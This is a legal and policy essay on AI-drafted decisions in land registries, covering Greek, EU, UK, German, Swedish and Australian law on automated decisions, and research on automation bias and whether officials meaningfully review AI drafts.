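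As enacted in 2022, article 4 let public bodies use AI to make or support decisions that affect people's rights only if a specific legal provision allowed it and included suitable safeguards. Article 11 of Law 5142/2024 looks like such a provision, but it is less clear whether its safeguards are suitable. The article leaves the decision to a person and refers to other laws for the other safeguards, but it doesn't require accuracy tests or enough time for review.

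The 2022 law added three practical duties:

- Before using the system, the public body had to assess its effects. The assessment had to cover the purpose of the system, the kinds of decisions and data involved, the risks to people's rights and the expected benefits.
- The body had to publish basic information about the system, including when it started operating, how it worked and which decisions it made or supported.
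- The contractor had to give the body the information it needed to meet its duty of transparency, and to supply the system on terms that let the body study how it worked and improve it.

The last duty will be the hardest to enforce for a registry that buys a service built on a commercial language model. The Greek ministry can examine the instructions its application sends to the model, the documents it includes and the rules it applies to the answer, but it cannot examine the inner workings of OpenAI's model in the same way. It can still test the whole application on old deeds with known outcomes, and its contract can require notice before the supplier changes the model.

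These duties may no longer apply in the same form. Law 5321/2026, which took effect on 20 July 2026, implements the EU's AI regulation in Greece and amends the 2022 law. In its report on the bill, the State General Accounting Office mentioned repeals as well as new rules. The enacted version, Βουλή των Ελλήνων's *Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689* (2026), includes a separate article on a register of AI systems. A Greek public body therefore has to work from the consolidated text rather than the 2022 law or older guidance on it. Whatever that text requires, the Cadastre would be wise to carry out an assessment and secure the contractor's cooperation, because it cannot supervise the tool without them.

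The new law also determines which authority supervises public bodies. PwC's *Νέο εθνικό πλαίσιο για την εφαρμογή του AI Act στην Ελλάδα* (2026) identifies the Hellenic Data Protection Authority as the main supervisor for prohibited uses of AI, one group of high-risk systems and transparency duties. Whether the Cadastre's tool is high-risk depends on EU law.

Greece seems likely to add more provisions for particular services. An amendment to the 2026 bill proposed AI support for assessing and managing State aid. Separate provisions let the legislature fit safeguards to each kind of decision, but they may also give citizens different protection at each office.

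### Permission, deeming and silence

German and Swedish laws expressly permit software to decide cases alone. Some Australian statutes instead treat the computer's decision as the decision of a minister or senior official. Many other laws do not mention computers, so courts have to work out what an automated letter or approval means.

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative act if another legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Discretion means that the authority may choose between several lawful outcomes. Section 24 requires an authority that uses automated systems to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automated process would miss. Section 35a does not cover German land registration, because local courts keep the land register under separate rules, but registries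 elsewhere can still learn from its design.

A ban on automating discretionary decisions gives limited protection here, because registrars in principle have little discretion. They must enter a valid deed and refuse an invalid one. Anna's case has only one right answer, but someone still has to read two documents and understand that they describe different plots. A registry that copied section 35a without further limits could conclude that it may automate sales by agents, because the law leaves the official no choice about the outcome. The registry also needs a rule about how hard the facts are to establish.

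Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act allows one official to make a decision alone, several to make it together, or the authority to make it automatically. It does not limit automation to cases without discretion, and it gives a registry almost no guidance on which deeds to process automatically. This general permission does not make every automated process lawful, because the authority must still meet its other duties, such as giving reasons.

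Two Australian statutes make a senior official responsible for decisions made by computer programs. Under section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, the minister may arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and the law then treats the minister as having made them. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for the head of the department. This is called deeming, because the law treats something as having happened whether or not it did.

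Deeming a program's decision to be the minister's gives a dissatisfied person a decision to challenge and a public officeholder to name as the opponent. But the minister did not consider the case, so nobody can sensibly ask what the minister took into account. Section 495B of the Migration Act partly makes up for this by letting the minister replace a malfunctioning program's decision with one more favourable to the applicant.

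That remedy would be dangerous in a land registry. Maria's application succeeded, so no other decision could be more favourable to her, and Anna is the person who needs help. A registry that borrows from the Australian statutes should allow correction in favour of anyone whose rights the entry affects, subject to protecting people who relied on the register in good faith.

An older British provision, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The officer must answer for the program but does not have to look at each claim. A registry that wants to automate mortgage releases could combine this idea with the German one. The statute would list the types of case the software may settle, and the registry would name an officer who is responsible for the rules and has the power to switch the program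 off.

### Pintarich and the letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia, shows the danger of leaving the matter to the courts. Mr Pintarich owed income tax and interest. A tax official entered information into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest, if he paid by the end of January 2015.

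Mr Pintarich paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed a large amount of interest. He argued that the letter recorded a decision to release him from the interest, and that the office could not reverse that decision.

Two of the three judges ruled against him. In their view, a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. The letter looked like an outward expression, but there was no decision behind it because the official had never considered whether to cancel the interest.

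Justice Kerr disagreed. He argued that the legal idea of a decision must keep up with how governments now work, since computers already make decisions without human thought in each case. In his view, a reasonable person would have understood the letter as a decision, and if an authority could avoid being bound by such a letter by showing that nobody had thought about it, people could no longer rely on what the authority sends them. The High Court of Australia refused permission to appeal further.

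The majority had a point that Parliament gave officials the authority to cancel interest, and that a badly filled template should not count as an exercise of that authority. But the outcome made the person least able to prevent the mistake pay for it. The tax office wrote the template, chose the system and controlled the evidence about what its official had been thinking.

A land registry could face the same dispute. Suppose its software sends Maria an approval notice before the official has looked at the deed, and she pays the rest of the price because of it. On the majority's view, the registry may not have decided anything. Her position would be stronger if the entry were already in the register, because under title registration the entry itself has legal effect. Registries can avoid much of the uncertainty by preventing the software from sending a notice until an authorised person has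 signed.

It is harder to say whether an official who clicks "approve" without reading has made a decision. The official has signed but hasn't reached a conclusion. If a court applied the majority's test strictly, the registry could use its own carelessness to argue that no decision was made. A statute should rule out that defence by providing that a signed decision counts as a decision until a court or the registry sets it aside. Anna would then have a decision to challenge, and Maria would know her legal position.

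In 2023 Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, recommended a clear legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation on such a framework in November 2024.

### Blame without control

Even when a rule makes clear who decided, the wrong person may take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

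One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on misleading information.

The draft in Anna's case has the same kind of fault. A tick beside "power of attorney" shows only that the file contains one, but a hurried official may think it confirms that Petros had authority to sell. If the head signs and the error is discovered, the decision will carry the head's name, while the file won't name the people who designed the tick.

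Elish also discussed the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over at once in confusing conditions. A registry official has a much better chance of catching a mistake. No deed has to go into the register within seconds, and the official can open the documents, ask the applicant for an explanation or refuse the entry. An official who ignores a clear warning therefore deserves more blame than a pilot who misreads a failing instrument in an emergency. But the official loses this advantage if managers set a daily target that leaves two minutes for each deed.

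A registry should not respond to Elish by leaving the official's name off the decision, because a decision is easier to challenge when it names an official. The applicant can check whether that person had authority, the court knows whose reasoning to examine, and the registry can ask the official what happened. Without a name, each participant can blame another, and Anna may spend months finding out which office should answer her.

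Registries can keep an official's name on a decision and still share responsibility fairly, because the official can be its author in an appeal without being liable for every fault that led to it. Existing law already partly separates the two. Under the general Greek rules for civil servants, an injured person claims against the public body rather than the official, who has to reimburse the state only for damage caused intentionally or by gross negligence. In England and Wales, members of HM Land Registry are not liable in damages for their registration work unless they acted in bad faith. Officials therefore more often risk disciplinary action, a criminal investigation or damage to their careers than having to pay the value of a house.

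### Allocating responsibility

The table shows a suggested allocation of responsibility for a registry that uses AI-drafted decisions, in which each party answers for what it could have prevented. The sanctions depend on national law and the contract with the supplier.

| Who | Answers for what | To whom | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding official | Considering the case and applying the law to it | The court on appeal, and the registry as employer | Reversal of the decision; disciplinary action; repayment to the state for serious fault |
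| Head of the agency | Workload, training, tests of the software and the choice of checks | The board, the ministry and public auditors | A critical audit; dismissal; a damages claim against the agency |
| Ministry | The legal basis, the budget and the decision to introduce the software | Parliament, the courts and supervisory authorities | Political criticism; a ruling that the process is unlawful; an order to change or stop it |
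| Software supplier | Performance as agreed, and disclosure of known faults and changes to the model | The registry as customer | Repairs at its own expense; contractual damages; loss of the contract |
| Notary or lawyer who filed | The accuracy of the deed and the authority of the people who signed it | The client, the professional body and sometimes an injured third party | Professional discipline; a damages claim; prosecution for knowing fraud |

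The supplier is less accountable in practice than its row in the table suggests. Anna has no contract with the supplier, and the registry can enforce only the terms of its own contract. If those terms require only that the software be available during office hours, a supplier can meet them with drafts that are often wrong. The contract should set error limits for each type of deed, describe how the registry will measure errors, and oblige the supplier to help investigate a wrong draft.

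The notary's row is easy to forget because the notary's work comes before the registry's. A registry that catches many errors in deeds may encourage careless filing, because notaries and lawyers will start to treat its software as their own final check. The registry can counter this by recording which professional filed each defective deed and reporting repeated serious faults to the professional body.

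In Anna's case, Petros answers for selling land that he had no authority to sell, and his liability depends partly on whether he knew. The notary who drew up the deed had the power of attorney and should have checked it against the parcel. The head of the cadastral office signed without making the same check. The supplier may have done nothing wrong, because the registry had ordered a check that the document was present, and the software performed it correctly. Whoever approved that specification for the registry is responsible for the misleading tick, and the head of the agency has to explain whether the official had enough time to open the document behind it.

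## Finding out what human involvement the law requires

Even if a registry names an official on every decision, it can break the law if that official has too little part in making them. Two EU laws affect how much involvement is enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people made by any kind of software. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025.

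An EU registry should start with the GDPR, which already applies to it in full. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, and they may never apply to many registries.

### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with such effects. The court also read the article as a general prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. That helps Anna, who does not know that anyone has applied to register her land.

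The condition about effects is usually easy to meet. Maria can lose her place in the queue if her application is refused, and an approval replaces Anna's name in the register with Maria's. Article 22 protects anyone the decision concerns, so it protects Anna even though she took no part in the application. However, it protects only human beings, so it will not normally cover a sale between two companies.

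Article 22 of the GDPR may apply even if a registry's software assesses documents rather than people. The article covers automated processing "including profiling" (using personal data to assess or predict something about a person), which suggests that it covers other processing too. A registry could argue that the article is only about judging people, since the GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. That argument could succeed, but it would be unwise to design a process that depends on it.

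The word "solely" is difficult to interpret. In guidelines from 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. Courts don't have to follow these guidelines, but a data protection authority probably will.

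The head of a Greek cadastral office has the authority to reject the AI recommendation, because it is not binding, and presumably has the competence to do so. If the head also considers the relevant data, by comparing Anna's power of attorney with the deed, Article 22 does not apply, even if the head then makes a mistake. If the head signs the draft unread, the approval probably still rests solely on automated processing.

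### Whether the draft can itself be the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* could bring a registry under Article 22 by another route. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

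The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

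A recommendation that officials almost always accept looks similar to a credit score, but it is even closer to a decision because it names the outcome and may come with reasons. If the head of office signs nearly every draft, the draft plays the "determining role" that the CJEU saw in the score. Calling the draft preparatory would not help the registry much, since the court refused to treat the score as a mere preparatory act.

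There are two good arguments on the other side. The first is that the gap in protection arose because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. A registry that runs its own software has the draft and the file, so it can explain the decision to Anna and correct it. This argument is weaker if an outside company produces the drafts and keeps its methods secret.

The second argument is that a high acceptance rate does not prove that an official relies on the software. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score. Most deeds are probably valid, so a careful official will agree with most drafts. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 drafts are wrong. An official who corrects all 20 and accepts the rest has an acceptance rate of 98%. That is close to the 100% rate of an official who accepts every draft without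 reading it and so leaves the decisions to the software.

The CJEU did not set a percentage, and according to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, it remains unclear what "draws strongly" means in practice. The better view is that a high acceptance rate alone should not bring a registry under the SCHUFA ruling. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. A registry with a high acceptance rate therefore needs other evidence that its officials examine the documents and reject bad drafts. Greece does not appear to have published any such evidence, so an outsider can conclude only that its arrangement is lawful as written.

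### The exception for decisions authorised by law

If Article 22 applies, the registry needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. The registry handles deeds under a statute rather than a contract with the landowner, and Maria's consent cannot cover Anna, so it must rely on authorisation by law. Sweden, for example, has given its authorities this authorisation in general terms.

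The authorising law must contain safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include measures to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data, keep the data secure and prevent discrimination. People must also have at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

Article 11 of Greece's Law 5142/2024 would be a weak basis for automated decisions, because it authorises only recommendations. The German court in the SCHUFA case had a similar doubt about national legislation, which regulated how businesses may use a score but not how an agency may produce one. If a Greek court found that the AI drafts were in effect the decisions, the Cadastre could hardly rely on Article 11 to defend them.

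The safeguards also work better for applicants than for other owners, because Anna cannot challenge an approval she has not heard of. A legislature that authorises automatic entries should therefore require the registry to notify the registered owner before the entry takes effect.

Stricter conditions apply to automated decisions based on health data and other sensitive information. For example, a power of attorney may come with a doctor's letter confirming that the owner has lost mental capacity. Software may not decide such a case alone unless the owner has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards. An owner who has lost capacity is unlikely to be able to consent. The simplest solution is to send every file that contains medical evidence to an official.

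### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One change would loosen the exception for contracts. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, criticised this change in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, arguing that companies could then justify automation simply by having built their business model around it.

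The member states' governments seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22, which is consistent with EDRi's account but does not prove it.

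The law has not changed yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and the two institutions can negotiate only after that. A registry should therefore base its plans on the current Article 22. A looser exception for contracts would make little difference anyway, because a registry does not act under a contract.

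### Whether the AI Act treats drafting as high-risk

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act applies only to certain kinds of technology. According to its preamble, it should not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If the Greek Cadastre and notaries went ahead with automatic approval based on matching fields, and the system were purely rule-based, it might fall outside the AI Act but would clearly make automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act covers the current Greek tool because it uses a language model.

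Whether such a tool is high-risk depends mainly on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. Land registration is not on the list. One entry covers software that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential public assistance, such as healthcare, but registering a house sale is hard to describe as assistance. The closest match is point 8(a), which covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a specific case.

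Drafting a registration decision is the same kind of work. Dešić and Belanić (2026) explain in *Umjetna inteligencija u digitalnoj transformaciji zemljišnoknjižnog postupka* that before allowing an entry, a Croatian court must establish that the register shows no obstacle, that there is no reason to doubt the parties' capacity or authority, and that the documents support the application and have the required form. Software that checked whether Petros had authority to sell would be interpreting a document and applying the law to it, but it is unclear whether it would be doing so for a judicial authority.

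In Croatia, Austria and Germany, courts keep the land register. Dešić and Belanić conclude that AI for land registration is high-risk, and they give drafting land register decisions as an example of a use under Annex III. This is their own interpretation, since the annex does not mention registers. They also argue that entries directly affect property rights. That is a good reason for the EU to add land registration to the annex, but under the current Act, a serious effect on someone's rights does not make a system high-risk unless its use is already listed.

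One could reply that a court does administrative work when it makes a routine entry. The CJEU took this view in *Salzmann* (2001), where an Austrian district court handling a land register application had sent it questions about EU law. The CJEU declined to answer because the district court had no dispute to settle and was acting as an administrative authority. It did answer similar questions from the appeal court later in the same case. *Salzmann* was about which courts may refer questions to the CJEU, so it does not settle what "judicial authority" means in the AI Act, but it gives court-run registers a respectable argument.

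The AI Act's preamble also excludes purely ancillary administrative work in courts from high-risk status, but its examples are tasks such as anonymising judgments and handling internal communication. Deciding who owns a house is very different from these tasks. A court-run register would be prudent to prepare for high-risk status, because building in oversight from the start would be easier than changing the system after thousands of entries.

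In Greece, by contrast, an administrator uses the drafts and the cadastral judge only hears challenges. The arrangements for the Dodecanese, as vimatisko.gr describes them, keep the two roles separate. If the head of office finds that a slip in one of the judge's older orders makes the order impossible to carry out, the head must send it back to the judge with reasons. The Greek tool therefore probably falls outside point 8(a), unless the cadastral judge starts using it to decide challenges.

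The same software could thus be classed as high-risk in Zagreb but not in Athens, even though a wrong approval would harm the owner as much in either city. A registry's software is not necessarily safe because the registry falls outside the list.

### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A court-run register can still avoid high-risk status if its software poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. Article 6(3) of the AI Act allows this for four kinds of work:

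- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming files by format,
- improving work that a person has already completed, such as correcting the language of a finished decision,
- detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, such as an unusual refusal, without replacing or influencing the official's assessment unless a person properly reviews it,
- preparing for an assessment, such as making handwritten deeds searchable.

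A drafted decision does not fit well under any of these, since its purpose is to influence the outcome. Point 8(a) covers only systems that assist a judicial authority, so someone always decides afterwards. If a supplier could claim the exemption for preparation on the ground that an official makes the final decision, point 8(a) would cover almost nothing.

A registry could make the exemption more plausible by having the official decide first and the software then flag anything unusual for the official to reconsider. This would also help with Article 22, because the official would have formed a view without seeing a recommendation. It would save much less time, though, and saving time is usually the reason for buying the software.

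The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market or into service. A public authority can be the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The Greek ministry would probably be the provider of the Cadastre's tool, so it could not leave these duties to Microsoft or OpenAI.

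### What Article 14 demands of human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

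Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not require a person to confirm every output. Dešić and Belanić go further than the article does when they write that a high-risk system may not make legally binding decisions without an official's confirmation. For most registries, Article 22 of the GDPR and national land registration law are the stronger reasons to have an official decide each case.

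The Greek arrangement would meet some of these requirements if they applied, because officials may disregard any draft without explaining why. But the tick beside "power of attorney" makes the output easy to misinterpret. The claim at the launch that staff needed no training to use the tool would also be hard to reconcile with Articles 14 and 26.

These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include drafting software. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom attributed the delay to the need to have standards and support measures in place first. The EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

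Registries may have longer to make systems already in use comply. As adopted in 2024, Article 111 of the AI Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to do this for existing high-risk systems, unless a significant design change made the duties apply earlier. Replacing the language model or letting the tool recommend outcomes for new types of deed could well count as significant. A registry that wants to rely on the 2030 date should check the amended text and keep a record of design changes.

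### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

Dešić and Belanić report that HM Land Registry uses AI to compare documents and that its staff then review and confirm the proposed decisions. The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the main general rules on human involvement come from data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

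Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act gives little guidance on what "meaningful" means. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, but this factor is of little help for decisions about deeds. The government can also make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

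The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, began revising its guidance after the Act passed, so a registry should check the latest version. In its earlier guidance on AI, the office expected reviewers to weigh the recommendation against other available information and to have the authority and competence to reject it. On that approach, a caseworker is meaningfully involved if they read the power of attorney rather than only clicking "approve".

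The UK and the EU therefore restrict much the same decisions, but in different ways. EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies, whereas UK law generally permits them with safeguards, and has stricter rules for sensitive data. Under the UK safeguards, the organisation must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

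If the Greek arrangement operated under UK rules, signing Anna's draft without reading it would not by itself break the rules on automated decisions. But the registry would have to give Anna information about the decision and a way to contest it. It would probably provide neither, because it would believe its official had decided the case. A UK registry that is unsure whether its reviews are meaningful should provide the safeguards anyway.

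Data protection law also does not give anyone the power to register land. Even if Articles 22A to 22D allow HM Land Registry to automate a decision, section 100 of the Land Registration Act 2002 still appears to prevent it from doing so.

### From facts to duties

The right row in this table depends on what staff do in practice, which may differ from the registry's rules. More than one row can apply to the same registry.

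| Facts | Duties in the EU | Duties in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies or sorts data, and an official decides from the documents | Follow the general GDPR rules. In a court-run register, the provider also documents why Article 6(3) exempts the system. | Follow the general data protection rules. |
| Software drafts, and an official examines the documents and corrects wrong drafts | Keep evidence of the examination, to show that Article 22 does not apply. | Keep evidence that the involvement is meaningful. |
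| Software drafts, and officials sign almost everything unread | Assume that Article 22 applies. Restore real review, or stop until a law with safeguards authorises the process. | Inform the people affected, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Check that land registration law allows the process. |
| A language model drafts decisions for a court-run register | Prepare for high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, including Article 14. Check Article 22 separately. | No equivalent duty. |
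| A rule-based program registers deeds without a person | Obtain a law that authorises this and contains safeguards. The AI Act probably does not apply. | Provide the same four safeguards, and obtain a power to automate under land registration law. |
| The file contains health data, such as a doctor's letter about capacity | Send it to an official, unless the stricter conditions for sensitive data are met. | Send it to an official, unless the stricter conditions for sensitive data are met. |

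## Designing the official's review of a draft

The head of the cadastral office can catch the mistake in Anna's case by reading the power of attorney, which is in the file, is a few pages long, and mentions only the olive grove. The head may sign anyway, because the draft recommends approval and the next deed is waiting. Catching such mistakes depends partly on officials' skill, but also on what the registry shows them on screen, how many deeds it expects them to finish, and how managers react when someone disagrees with the software.

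### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. An official who signs a drafted refusal based on a misread clause makes an error of commission. Anna's case involves both kinds, since the draft wrongly recommends approval and contains nothing about which land the power covers. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because the draft gives the official no false statement to check.

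Officials may also follow advice only when it fits what they already believe. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference to their trust. An official who thinks a certain notary's deeds are always in order may likewise welcome a drafted approval and argue with a drafted refusal. The draft then makes the official more confident, even though nobody has checked anything new.

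Three earlier Dutch experiments, published in 2023, tested for this problem in public administration. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence and came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants followed a negative prediction more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whichever source it came from. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert to such bias. A registry should still watch for officials following unfavourable drafts more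 readily when the people affected belong to stereotyped minorities, because deeds show people's names and often their nationality.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants first made an identification, and some then saw AI advice that contradicted it. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were significantly more likely to dismiss correct advice than to make such a switch. Too much distrust can also harm Anna. If the software had recommended refusal and the head had ignored it, Maria would still have become the owner.

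### People checking the output of language models

Caseworkers who advise the public face some of the same difficulties as registry officials. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years' experience on average. The researchers asked each one to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance, which let them set the share of correct ones anywhere between 53% and 100%.

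The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the best suggestions, of which at least 96% were right, reached 76%, and even those with the worst reached 57%. But wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy, especially on the questions that the control group had found easiest, where it fell by two-thirds. Caseworkers who would probably have answered correctly on their own followed the wrong suggestion instead. They also ignored good suggestions. On the hardest questions, those with a chatbot that was always right scored only 65%, though they could have scored 100% by copying it.

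A registry with similar results would see its average accuracy rise and might conclude that its officials were reviewing the drafts well, even though they could be missing errors they would have caught without a draft. The mistake in Anna's file could be one of these, because an olive grove is easy to tell from a house. The experiment may exaggerate the danger for officials who open the deed, because its caseworkers had to rely on memory.

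The closest published comparison to a registry comes from a Californian court. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines claims by companies that buy unpaid debts. A court may give a default judgment when the person sued does not respond, and fewer than 9% of defendants in Californian debt collection cases respond. The person who stands to lose is usually absent, as with a wrong approval in a land registry, and court staff have to find the defects themselves.

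The researchers first audited 100 cases in which the court had already given judgment. They found that 37 contained errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment, four should have led to a smaller award, and four had defects so serious that the court should not have given judgment. Busy staff had missed these problems in ordinary review, so a registry without AI may have a poor record too.

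They then built an assistant that uses a language model to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents prove each sale of the debt from one company to the next. In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 case files, which averaged about 55 pages, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some students had the assistant. For the average requirement, those students were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students had to search through many documents. There, those with the assistant made up to 53% fewer errors and took up to 33% less time.

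This result is encouraging for a registry that wants software to find clauses in long contracts. But if a student ran out of time, the system recorded the remaining requirements as satisfied, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from students finishing more of the work rather than judging it better. The average also combines cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong, and the experiment with caseworkers suggests that people can perform very differently in the two.

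Small obstacles on the screen can also affect whether officials correct a draft. In the *Bias in the Loop* (2025) experiment, 2,784 paid online participants had to extract greenhouse gas emissions from ten tables in company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A registry can easily create the same problem by letting officials approve a draft with one click but making them fill in a form to change it.

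The participants in these experiments were not deciding real cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. The choice of participants may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. Registry officials may therefore do better than these experiments suggest, though a daily target could also give them reason to hurry.

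### What ten minutes allows

In Protothema's *Kyranakis*, from September 2024, the deputy minister responsible said a legal check took around 30 minutes on average. The reduction reported from the tests would bring that down to between 10 and 15 minutes, a saving of 15 to 20 minutes on an average contract. Stelios Sakaretsios, the Cadastre's president, told Protothema in June 2025 that a full legal check took less than ten minutes with AI, compared with up to two hours before. The two accounts may roughly agree about how long the check takes now, but Sakaretsios's figures imply a saving of more than nine-tenths because they use the longest earlier checks as the baseline instead of the average.

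Some Greek contracts exceed 200 pages. An official who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds for a 300-word page, so a ten-minute review covers about eight pages. In a 200-page contract, the official therefore checks the passages the software selected and has to trust the software about the other 192 pages.

Officials probably did not read every word before the tool arrived either. At the same speed, a 200-page contract takes four hours, twice the longest time Sakaretsios gave, so they must have skimmed and chosen what to skip. Now the software largely determines what they skip. This could be an improvement, because software doesn't get tired by page 150. But an experienced official who sees that an agent is selling knows to look for limits on the agent's authority, while the software finds only what it was designed to find.

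The Californian research suggests how long a more careful check would take. Before the experiment, Worledge and colleagues had law students check the files against detailed guidelines without AI, which took an average of 14 minutes per case. At that rate, 200 pages would take about 51 minutes, or 38 minutes if an assistant saved a quarter of the time. Debt files differ from Greek contracts, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that ten minutes is plausible for a short, ordinary sale and much too little for the longest contracts.

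### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow wrong advice, overlook what the algorithm missed and override it at the wrong times. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by saying that a person has the final word. When something goes wrong, that person can take the blame, becoming the "crumple zone" that Elish described.

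Ministers have given an assurance that a person makes the decisions when the Greek tool is used, but this means little without evidence that the person catches the software's mistakes. Working conditions add to the problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a comment that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

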